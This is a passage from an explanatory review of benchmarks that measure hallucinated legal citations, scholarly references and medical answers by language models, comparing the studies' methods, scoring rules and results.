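Every case in the main existence test was real, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "yes". Dahl and colleagues therefore ran a second test with invented cases, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, each with a plausible citation. These are the results for the courts of appeals, without worked examples:

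| Model | Said a real case exists | Said an invented case exists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.7% | 79.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 97.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 | 76.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 2 | 84.3% | 0% |

Only GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 tended to say that a case existed whether it was real or invented. Dahl and colleagues describe GPT-4 and Llama 2 as biased towards denying that cases exist, and Llama 2 did deny every real case when the prompt included worked examples. But in the results above, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both accepted most real cases and hardly any invented ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. The invented names may have made this easier.

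Two other tests used false premises. The researchers asked what a judge had argued in a dissent the judge never wrote, and in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case it has never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and the false overruling in 53%. PaLM 2 accepted almost every false premise.

Llama 2 accepted at most 3% of the false premises, partly because it often replied that the case or the judge did not exist. Both were real, but the scoring counted this reply as a successful rejection of the premise. The overruling prompt ended with an instruction to provide only the year. Phare's results suggest that such an instruction makes some models less likely to correct a mistake, so the wording may have raised the acceptance rates on that test.

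### Legal research tools that search for sources

Lawyers can avoid some of these problems by using a tool that retrieves real cases before answering. Magesh and colleagues tested three such products in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without retrieval for comparison.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and preregistered the set, filing it publicly before running the test, to prevent themselves from choosing questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular court or date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise, including one about a pedestrian charged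 with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on someone's solar panels.

People with legal training first decided whether each answer was correct. If it was, they checked whether the cited sources supported its main claims.

| Answer | Source supports the claim | Source does not support the claim | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
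| Incorrect | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

Refusals and irrelevant replies also counted as incomplete. A fourth evaluator independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original verdict on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

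Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw all hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles written by the company's own lawyers, and it often found nothing useful. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw.

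Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. Assuming that errors occur independently and at a constant rate per word, about 26% of Lexis+ AI's answers would have failed if they had been as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore account for about half of the gap between the two tools' failure rates.

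### What the 17–33% includes

Between 17% and 33% of the tools' answers contained a false statement or a citation that failed to support a claim. These figures are often misread as the rate of invented citations. Magesh and colleagues do not report a separate rate for invented cases, and most of the errors they describe involve real cases.

Westlaw's tool, for example, gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court has no power to do. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, it presented the defendant company's promise to respect players' intellectual property as the court's ruling. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision that struck it down.

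In one answer, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. But a program that only looked up case names would have passed most of these answers.

A test that checks only citations would also miss false claims that carry no citation. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case. They suspect that the system adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, the statements that most need checking would be the hardest for lawyers to check, because they come without a citation.

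False premises caused less trouble than they had in the closed-book tests. Accuracy was higher on false-premise questions than in any other category, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the mistake. However, the graders also passed a tool if it refused to answer and mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. The result is also imprecise because there were only 22 such questions.

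This test shows that retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations, contrary to what some of the marketing implied. Like other benchmarks built from difficult questions, it does not estimate how often lawyers meet errors in their daily work. Only the companies know what their customers usually ask.

### The companies' responses

Magesh and colleagues published their first results without Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had turned down three requests for access. The company then gave them access, and they ran the same questions on the tool in late May 2024. For the new version of the paper, they also rechecked every answer they had marked as hallucinated, with almost identical results.

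LexisNexis released a second generation of its assistant after the test ended in April 2024, so the published scores apply to the earlier version of Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues noticed that version's answers changing even during the test. With the new release, LexisNexis said its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That promise again covers only the links, not answers like the one that cited *Byrd*.

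### Provisions that do not exist

Statutes allow a different kind of test because each has a fixed list of numbered articles. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) compares the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The benchmark has 60 questions on each law, in Arabic and English. Twenty-four ask which article governs a given subject. Another 18 ask whether a particular article governs it, and half of those 18 contain a false premise.

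The other 18 are trap questions, to which the right answer is that no such article exists. Some concern rights in the GDPR that are not in the Saudi law, such as the right to move personal data from one company to another. Others concern deadlines that the Saudi government set in regulations rather than in the law itself. A model asked which article of the law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach should answer that none does. Another trap concerns Article 32, which a later amendment repealed.

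Alrajeh tested three free-to-use models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The instructions allowed the answers "no such article" and "unsure", so the models did not have to guess. When asked which article governed a subject, they were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. The language of the question made no consistent difference, and asking in English did not improve the answers about the Saudi law.

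The models correctly abstained on 89% of the traps about the GDPR, compared with 50% for the Saudi law. They supplied an article for six of the nine traps about regulatory deadlines and described the content of the repealed article in two of four attempts, but those last two samples are tiny. Usage limits on the free services also cut the responses from a planned 720 to 372, of which Gemini gave only 55.

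Most of what Alrajeh calls "fabrication" is citing a real but wrong article, which is closer to an unsupported citation than to a fabricated reference. On the Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one. When asked about a right that the Saudi law lacks, the models never gave the GDPR's article number for it. An article number that is off by one looks plausible, and checking that the article exists would not catch the error.

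The models' confidence ratings did not help identify wrong citations either, because the models gave 91% of them a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1. Alrajeh proposes looking up each cited article in the official text before the user sees the answer. That would work well when a program can compare the article's subject with the question, as it can here, but harder questions require someone to interpret the article.

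### Citations in exam essays

A model may cite more freely when it has to argue a case at length. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus answer 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question once with no help, once with sample essays, and once with sample essays plus the text of relevant statutes, for a total of 189 essays.

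A law graduate then found every mention of a statute or precedent and checked it against the real source. A mention was wrong if its name or number did not match a real statute or precedent, or if it misquoted one.

| | Mentions | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 2,575 | 381 | 14.8% |
| Precedents | 441 | 295 | 66.9% |

These are shares of mentions, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of questions or answers in the American tests. A correctly named statute also passed even if it did not support the argument. The comparison between statutes and precedents somewhat favours statutes, because a third of the essays came from prompts that supplied the text of statutes but no matching precedents. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the models had learned precedents much less well than statutes.

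OpenAI's o3 had a large influence on the totals, producing 60% of all the mentions and 80% of the wrong ones. With no help, it made about 32 mentions per essay and got 35% of them wrong, while GPT-4o made about five and got 12% wrong. GPT-4o made fewer false citations partly because it cited so little law. The law professors who marked the essays gave o3 almost 30 points out of 100 and GPT-4o 16, even though GPT-4o would rank well ahead by hallucination rate.

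Supplying the statutes reduced the rate of wrong mentions for every model, but not always for the same reason. The number of wrong mentions by o3 fell from 236 to 126. Claude 3 Opus's rate fell from 15% to 5% mainly because its total mentions more than doubled, presumably since it could now cite the supplied statutes. Its number of wrong mentions only fell from 21 to 18.

Choi and colleagues used a single annotator for these checks, so it is unknown how often a second annotator would have disagreed. The models they tested were also old by the time the study appeared.

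### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Some newer legal AI systems are agents: they plan a task, run searches, read the results and search again before they answer. An error at any step may affect later steps. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,414 Chinese-law tasks that examines the whole process. A language model checks the agent's reasoning, searches and final answer for 27 types of error. Nineteen concern the law or the facts of the case, such as citing a statute that does not exist or applying the wrong deadline. The other eight concern how the agent carries out the task, such as misreading a search result or contradicting itself.

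The main score is the share of runs with at least one error of any type. The best of the 18 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a method that alternates reasoning and searching, had an error in 89% of its runs, and the worst had one in almost 99%.

This does not mean that 89% of an agent's legal answers are false. The team kept a multiple-choice or other closed question only if six models had each failed it in all four attempts, so those questions are exceptionally hard. The 27 error types also include omissions, such as leaving out an exception to a rule or an important fact of the case. Omissions are serious faults in legal work but not necessarily false statements, so many of the errors fall outside the definition of factual hallucination used in the American tests.

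When the agents answered closed questions correctly, 68% of the runs still contained at least one legal error along the way, and 37% contained an error in the agent's process. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, particularly on questions this hard. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would count all these runs as correct, even though a lawyer who copied the reasoning into a memo would copy any errors in it too.

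Zhou and colleagues also found that some errors tend to occur together. Runs with a wrong deadline had a wrong route of appeal 2.8 times as often as they would if the two errors were unrelated. This makes sense because the deadline often determines which remedies remain available.

### Whether the authority supports this claim

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks should test for "legal warrant". Each important claim needs an authority that exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and situation, and is current on the date in question. The answer must also describe the authority's status correctly. For instance, it should not present a dissenting opinion as binding law, even though the opinion is a real source.

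In the main example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real and sets a 30-day limit for appeals, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, as it is here. If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer and citation would have been right.

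Whether an answer is correct can also depend on the date. Magesh and colleagues marked as hallucinated an answer from Ask Practical Law AI that the Fifth Circuit's law allowed a ban on gun purchases by people under domestic violence restraining orders. According to the article cited in the answer, the Fifth Circuit had ruled the federal ban on possessing guns unconstitutional. In June 2024, a few weeks after the test, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. A benchmark that does not record the date of its reference answer could keep marking such a response wrong after the law has changed.

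Under this proposal, graders would first pick out the consequential claims, meaning those that might change what a user does. For each one they would record the jurisdiction, date and type of source, and then choose one of seven labels. These include direct support, partial support, contradiction and "unsettled", for questions on which the authorities conflict. A weighted error rate would make dangerous mistakes count for more:

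weighted error = (sum of the weights of the unwarranted claims) / (sum of the weights of all consequential claims)

Suppose an answer contains two background claims with a weight of 1 each and a filing deadline with a weight of 5. If only the deadline is wrong, the simple error rate is 1/3, or 33%, but the weighted rate is 5/7, or 71%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want benchmark designers to set them in advance and report how much the results change with different weights.

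Graders would also assess whether the system should have answered, asked for a missing fact, corrected a false premise or declined. If a tenant asks how many days they have to file a claim over broken heating but doesn't say where the home is, the system should ask for the location and explain whatever doesn't depend on it. Dahl and colleagues' formula gives a flat refusal the same score as a correct answer, but graders using this scheme would mark it down for withholding help the system could safely have given.

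The evidence for the scheme is thin so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried it on 18 answers they had written themselves, three for each of six questions, and did not test any models. Six of the answers gave a standard rule without checking the circumstances, and five of those failed. But the questions were designed to produce that result, so the exercise shows that people can apply the labels but does not measure how often real systems would fail.

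The scheme also overlaps in part with Magesh and colleagues' rules, under which graders would already have failed the 30-day answer because it is false for that user. The scheme adds a record of why the answer failed, which would help a developer decide whether to fix the search, the reading of the rule or the questions the system puts to users.

Another objection is the expert time required, which Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a first benchmark of 250 questions. They concede that difficult questions could take longer. As a next step, they propose a trial with 20 to 50 questions, several public systems and two graders for every answer. They accept that their case would be weaker if the extra labels rarely changed the outcome compared with simpler citation checks.

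## Academic test sets: invented papers, wrong details and misreported findings

Scholarly references are easier to check than most of what a chatbot writes, because each has a title, authors, a year and a journal or publisher. Many also have an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for one publication) or a number in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Researchers ask a model for references, split each one into these parts and look them up in public indexes. They must decide how much of a reference can be wrong before they call the work invented, and that decision can greatly change the reported rate of invented references.

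### Early counts of ChatGPT's references

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short papers on 42 topics. The topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy, were typical of first-year university courses. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder then searched Google Scholar, library catalogues and publishers' websites for all 636 works in the bibliographies. If a work still seemed invented, they browsed the journal issue in which it should have appeared.

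| Share of all references | GPT-3.5 (222 references) | GPT-4 (414 references) |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 55% | 18% |
| Real work, substantive error in the details | 20% | 20% |
| Real work, no substantive error | 26% | 62% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got details wrong in the same share of all references, so GPT-4 improved only by inventing fewer works. The study's reported error rate is lower for GPT-4 (24%, against 43% for GPT-3.5) because it counts only references to real works, and GPT-4 gave more of those. Most of the wrong details were dates, volume numbers and page numbers. The fabricated articles nearly always named a real journal, which made them look legitimate.

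Walters and Wilder also list six earlier studies of ChatGPT, which covered 732 references in total. About half of the references were fabricated, with rates ranging from 17% in one medical study to 94% in a geography study with only 18 references. In another of the medical studies, 47% of the references were fabricated and 87% of the real ones contained an error, so only about 7% of all the references were both real and accurate.

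### Asking the model who wrote the paper

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether a model's own answers could reveal which references it had invented. They asked six models to list five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each title in quotation marks. A title with no results counted as hallucinated.

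By this rule, GPT-4 hallucinated 47% of its titles, compared with 18% of its references in Walters and Wilder's test. Differences between the requests probably explain much of the gap. A narrow topic such as planning and scheduling in artificial intelligence has fewer famous works than Brexit, so a model that has to name five will run out of them sooner.

The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles, both directly and indirectly. For the direct version, they asked ten times whether the work existed. For the indirect version, they asked who wrote it in three separate sessions and had the model rate how far the lists overlapped. They borrowed the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare the details. A model should name the same authors each time for a real paper it has learned about, but its answers should vary for a paper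 it invented.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real title gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For GPT-4, the question about authors reached 0.88 and the simplest direct question reached 0.89. The question about authors did better than the direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two methods worked best for every model.

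As with court cases, a model's answers can be consistent but false. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the similar title was enough to produce the same wrong answer each time. Conversely, a model may give inconsistent answers about a real title if it has learned the title but not its authors.

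Agrawal and colleagues concede that looking titles up in an index would be more accurate, but they were more interested in the cause of the problem. If a model can often identify invented titles, changing how it generates text might prevent some inventions, so better training data may not be the only remedy.

Repetition is still a useful sign that a reference is real in newer models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models the same requests three times each. References that a model gave in only one of the three attempts matched a real work 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those it gave at least twice. But filtering out the one-off references would also discard the real works among them, which are likely to be less well known.

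### What counts as the same paper

Models often get a word of a title wrong, and so does the software that reads references out of PDF files. Most large tests therefore accept titles that are similar but not identical. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, compute a similarity score from the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, and accept a reference if the score is above 0.9. When they checked this cut-off, 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references written by models. By this rule, 13 models hallucinated between 14% and 95% of their references in 40 areas of computer science.

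Some invented titles fall almost exactly on that threshold. One of the models in Agrawal and colleagues' test, which included GPT-4, produced "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". A real paper has the same title but ends "for Grid Computing" instead of "in Cloud Computing". The two titles differ by seven edits out of 68 characters, a similarity of about 0.90.

Naser combines several fields into a score out of 100:

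score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

A reference that scores at least 80 counts as confirmed, and the main results treat everything below that as hallucinated. Naser also recalculated the rates with a cut-off of 65:

| Model | Hallucination rate, cut-off 80 | Hallucination rate, cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
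| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The lower cut-off cuts GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate by almost two-thirds and moves Llama 4 Maverick ahead of GPT-5-nano. It may also be more accurate. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and that model judged 71 of them to be real. References in that range make up 58% of those counted as hallucinated in the main results, while only 6% of those counted bear no resemblance to any indexed work. The headline rates therefore probably include many real papers with garbled details.

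Other tests give more weight to authors and identifiers. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, call a reference "verifiable" only if its title matches a real paper and at least one identifier leads to that paper. If only the title matches, they call it a partial match. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a benchmark for programs that check references, label a reference fake if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year is inconsistent with the record. They allow abbreviated names and a gap of up to two years between a preprint and the published version.

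Suppose a model gives this reference: "Agrawal, A., Moreno, L. and Whitfield, J. (2023), Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?", with a PubMed number that belongs to an article on orthodontics. The title, year and first author are right. Moreno and Whitfield are made up for this example, and the real coauthors are missing.

| Test | What has to match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
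| Agrawal and colleagues | Title, in a web search | Real |
| Xu and colleagues | Title, with a similarity above 0.9 | Valid |
| Naser | Weighted score of at least 80 | Confirmed |
| Walters and Wilder | Title and authors, at least nearly | Depends on whether the checker accepts one correct author |
| Topaz and colleagues | Title and an identifier | Partial match |
| Shi and colleagues | All five fields | Fake |

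Under Naser's formula, a reference with the right title and year earns 80 points for those alone, so it would pass even if every author were invented. If it also had the correct PubMed number, Topaz and colleagues would count it as verifiable, but not as correct in every field.

This reference would also pass a check that only tests whether the identifier opens a real page. The same check misses many references to papers that do not exist. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found 33 fabricated references with a DOI in literature reviews by GPT-4o, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

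Real books, reports and articles in other languages may be mistaken for invented ones because they are missing from the index. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, count any study that is not in PubMed as hallucinated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit of published papers, found that non-academic sources and badly parsed titles caused most of the false alarms in their first round of matching.

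### Current models without search

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it. The newest model dated from May 2026, and none could search the web. In 50 of the passages the removed reference was fabricated, so the models had no real paper to recover. The test accepts any real paper as an answer.

Across 24,518 responses, the models fabricated the reference in 55%, gave a partial match in 12%, gave a verifiable reference in 31% and declined in 2%. These averages include both flagship models and very small ones, such as Ministral 3B, which fabricated 98% of its references. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35% of theirs.

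Models that found real papers equally often differed greatly in how well they described them:

| Model | Verifiable, share of responses | Authors right, share of verifiable references | Right in every field, share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Across all the models, the journal and year of a verifiable reference were almost always right, but the authors were right only about half the time. When they were wrong, the first author was usually correct and the coauthors were invented. A reader could still find the paper from such a reference.

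Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10% of responses, but it declined to answer 52% of the time and fabricated 21% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13% of responses but rarely declined, so it fabricated a smaller share of the references it gave.

Models invent less about familiar subjects, as they do about famous court cases. In June 2025 Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a general and a specialised literature review on each of three mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, which has a very large literature, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The specialised reviews, on digital treatments, had a higher share of fabricated references than the general ones for binge eating disorder (46% against 17%) but a lower share for body dysmorphic disorder (24%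 against 32%). The study had only one review of each kind per disorder, with 176 references in all, so a single bad review could account for much of any of these differences.

Naser found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. With the stricter cut-off, the models hallucinated 27% of references in language technology and AI, 39% in biomedicine and 50% in structural engineering, where much of the literature is behind paywalls. Every model did worse when asked for recent works than when asked for foundational ones. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the models supplied any in 3,030 responses. The rates in these studies therefore apply only to requests for references.

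### Current models with search

Search should help most with details, because a model can copy them from the page it finds. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* with 931 papers from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author (or both authors if there were two) and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a file format for reference lists. Because all the papers exist, the experiment measures wrong details rather than how often a model would invent a paper.

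The models got 84% of the fields right, but only 51% of the entries were right in every field. The remaining 49% overstates the rate of hallucination, because the models left out a value in 10% of the fields, most often the issue number, and only 1.8% of the fields contained something with no identifiable source.

A paper's age and fame affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Accuracy by field was 93% for highly cited papers, 82% for rarely cited ones and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they can search. Slow indexing by search engines probably also contributes to the low accuracy on recent papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60% for those published in 2025 to 35% for those from 2026, although its training data end before 2025.

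Their rule for authors was also lenient, since it compared only the first author's surname. Requiring every surname to match lowered accuracy on that field from 91% to 80%. About a quarter of the entries that failed under the stricter rule differed only in the form of a name, such as the placement of "Ó" in an Irish surname. A third of them left out some coauthors.

A simple program removed many of these errors. It takes an identifier, fetches the official record from a bibliographic database and gives it to the model, which corrects its first draft. The share of fully correct entries rose from 51% to 78%, and fewer than 1% of the fields got worse. The program needs the identifier of the right paper.

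Bernstein and colleagues tested the ordinary paid version of ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026. Five medical students each asked it 70 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines and requested supporting references. Of the 2,736 references they received, 7% were fabricated and 49% were correct in every field. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a completely correct reference list. The students did not record whether ChatGPT had searched the web for each answer, so the results show what a user might get but not how search affected accuracy. Only one person checked each reference.

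The 7% figure is much better than Topaz and colleagues' results, but the two tasks were very different. ChatGPT could choose which works to cite on each guideline question, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a particular gap in a text.

Systems with search often cite web addresses, which require a different rule. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, treat an address as hallucinated if it does not work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has never saved a copy. A dead address with a saved copy counts as stale, since the page once existed. Ten systems hallucinated between 3% and 13% of their addresses by this rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, an agent that runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate and gave about 113 addresses per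 question. OpenAI's comparable agent hallucinated 3.5%, and most of its dead links were stale. The archive does not save every page, so some of the addresses counted as hallucinated may once have worked.

In a second test covering 32 fields, 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17% in healthcare and medicine. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. The status of some links remained uncertain because websites block automated visitors. A working link also shows only that a page exists.

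### Testing the programs that check references

No one can check millions of references by hand, so publishers and researchers increasingly use automatic checkers. Shi and colleagues built CiteAudit to measure how well these work. It has 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones, in two sets. For the first set, the team made 2,500 fakes by altering real references, changing the title in 1,000, the authors in another 1,000, and the venue, year or identifier in the remaining 500. The second set contains 467 faulty references found in actual manuscripts.

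CiteAudit can label a reference to a real paper as fake if, for example, the year is wrong. Walters and Wilder would record the same reference as a real work with an error. At least two of CiteAudit's authors reviewed every label in the benchmark.

| Checker | Fakes caught, altered set | Real references flagged, altered set | Fakes caught, manuscript set | Real references flagged, manuscript set |
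|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Shi and colleagues' system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references behave like natural ones, because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both sets, but the false alarms suggest otherwise. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in the first set, which are clean database entries, but nearly half of those in the second, which come from manuscripts and are messier. A checker chosen for its results on clean entries could therefore wrongly accuse many authors.

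Even the best system wrongly flagged 149 genuine references in the manuscript set, while correctly flagging 444 fakes, so a quarter of the references it flagged were genuine. Fakes make up 14% of the references in that set. In a journal with a lower proportion of fakes, a larger share of the flagged references would be genuine.

Some checkers only search for a matching record, while others compare authors, venue and year. *HALLMARK* (2026) therefore scores them all under one protocol. Its test material includes references that ChatGPT produced.

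### A correct reference to a false finding

A model could pass all these checks and still misreport what a paper found. For example, it could write that GPT-4 fabricated 55% of its references and cite Walters and Wilder with the right title, authors, journal, year and DOI. Every matching rule above would accept the reference, even though 55% was GPT-3.5's rate and GPT-4's was 18%.

A cited paper might also have nothing to do with the claim it is cited for. Topaz and colleagues count any real paper with a working identifier as verifiable, and they did not test whether it supported the text around the gap. Bernstein and colleagues did not test support either, and they describe their figure of 49% fully correct references as an upper bound on how many are reliable. CiteAudit also compares only bibliographic details.

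To catch a misreported finding, a test has to compare the claim with the text of the paper it cites. HalluHard does this for questions based on academic abstracts, with separate verdicts on the reference and on the content. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA's designers required answers that would not change over time. The reference passes but the content fails, so the claim counts as hallucinated.

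The judge also needs to read more than the abstract. According to the abstract of Linardon and colleagues' study, 20 of GPT-4o's 34 real references on body dysmorphic disorder were fully accurate, but the results section and the table both give 10. A judge that read only the abstract would accept the wrong number and mark the correct one as a hallucination.

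## Medical test sets: exam questions, planted errors and clinical text

A medical answer can be wrong about medicine in general, such as the cause of a disease, or about a particular patient. Exams supply thousands of general questions with agreed answers. To check a statement about a patient, someone with clinical training usually has to read a private record, and few researchers have done this. Only 5% of studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data, according to reviews cited in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025). Most of the others used exam-style questions or made-up patients.

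Phare has a few prompts on fictional diseases, and HalluHard asks about medical guidelines. The test sets below deal only with medicine.

### Altered exam questions

*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) collected 18,866 multiple-choice questions from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. It changed the questions to test whether models would defend wrong answers.

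In the false-confidence test, the model plays a teacher marking a student's answer, which the researchers pick at random. One exam question asks for the main cause of mitral stenosis, the narrowing of a heart valve, and offers congenital, rheumatic, coronary and infectious disease. If the student's answer is coronary disease, the model should reject it and choose rheumatic disease.

The none-of-the-above test replaces the correct option with "None of the above". One question is who coined the phrase "Clean Tooth Never Decays", with Pierre Fauchard, Dean and MJ Rihanna as the other options. GPT-3.5 chose Fauchard and supported this with an account of his 1728 book on dentistry. Falcon 40B, a freely downloadable model, chose "None of the above", but its explanation credited Dean with the phrase. The score depends only on the option chosen, so Falcon got full credit even though its explanation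 contradicted its choice.

The fake-question test has 1,858 nonsensical questions, some written by human experts and the rest by GPT-3.5. One asks which tissue finding would confirm Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, in a mermaid. GPT-3.5 chose the finding that doctors look for in humans. The answer key accepts only "I do not know", although another option is to give up because the question is absurd, which is also a sensible reply.

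The results, for models from 2023, are now of historical interest only:

| Model | False confidence | None of the above | Fake questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 28% | 72% |
| Llama 2 70B | 42% | 78% | 97% |
| Falcon 40B | 19% | 59% | 99.9% |

The right answer in the none-of-the-above test is always the same, so a model could get full marks by giving that answer every time. The fake-question test seems to have the same weakness, which may explain why Falcon 40B did almost perfectly on it but so badly on the false-confidence test.

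Pal and colleagues also report a score with a penalty for wrong answers, as many medical exams do:

score = (1/N) × (number right − 0.25 × number wrong)

Here N is the number of questions. On questions with five options, blind guessing scores zero on average, because one right answer in five earns 1 point and the four wrong ones lose 1 point in total. The formula gives a maximum score of 1, but the published scores run as high as 188.66. Most of them match the total number of points divided by 100. Llama 2 70B scored 188.66 on the none-of-the-above test, which by that calculation would mean it answered all 18,866 questions correctly. Its published accuracy on that test is 78%, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

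Later models have also had trouble with this kind of change. Normand and colleagues describe an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the right answer with "None of the above" in questions modelled on the US licensing exam. Accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 85% to 60%. The models may partly have been recognising familiar answers rather than working them out. But they had to choose from the list, and a model replying in its own words might have given the missing answer.

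### Matching papers to their identifiers

Med-HALT's other four tests are closed-book memory tests with 4,916 items each. Some items deliberately refer to a paper that doesn't exist, and the right answer is to say so.

| The model receives | It has to supply | Example | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abstract | The PubMed address | A made-up study of a magical flower in the land of the undead | "Unknown", which is correct |
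| A PubMed number | The title | "30903654e1", which belongs to no paper | The title of a review of anaesthesia for knee surgery |
| A title | The PubMed address | A real survey of paediatricians about telemedicine | An address with the wrong number |
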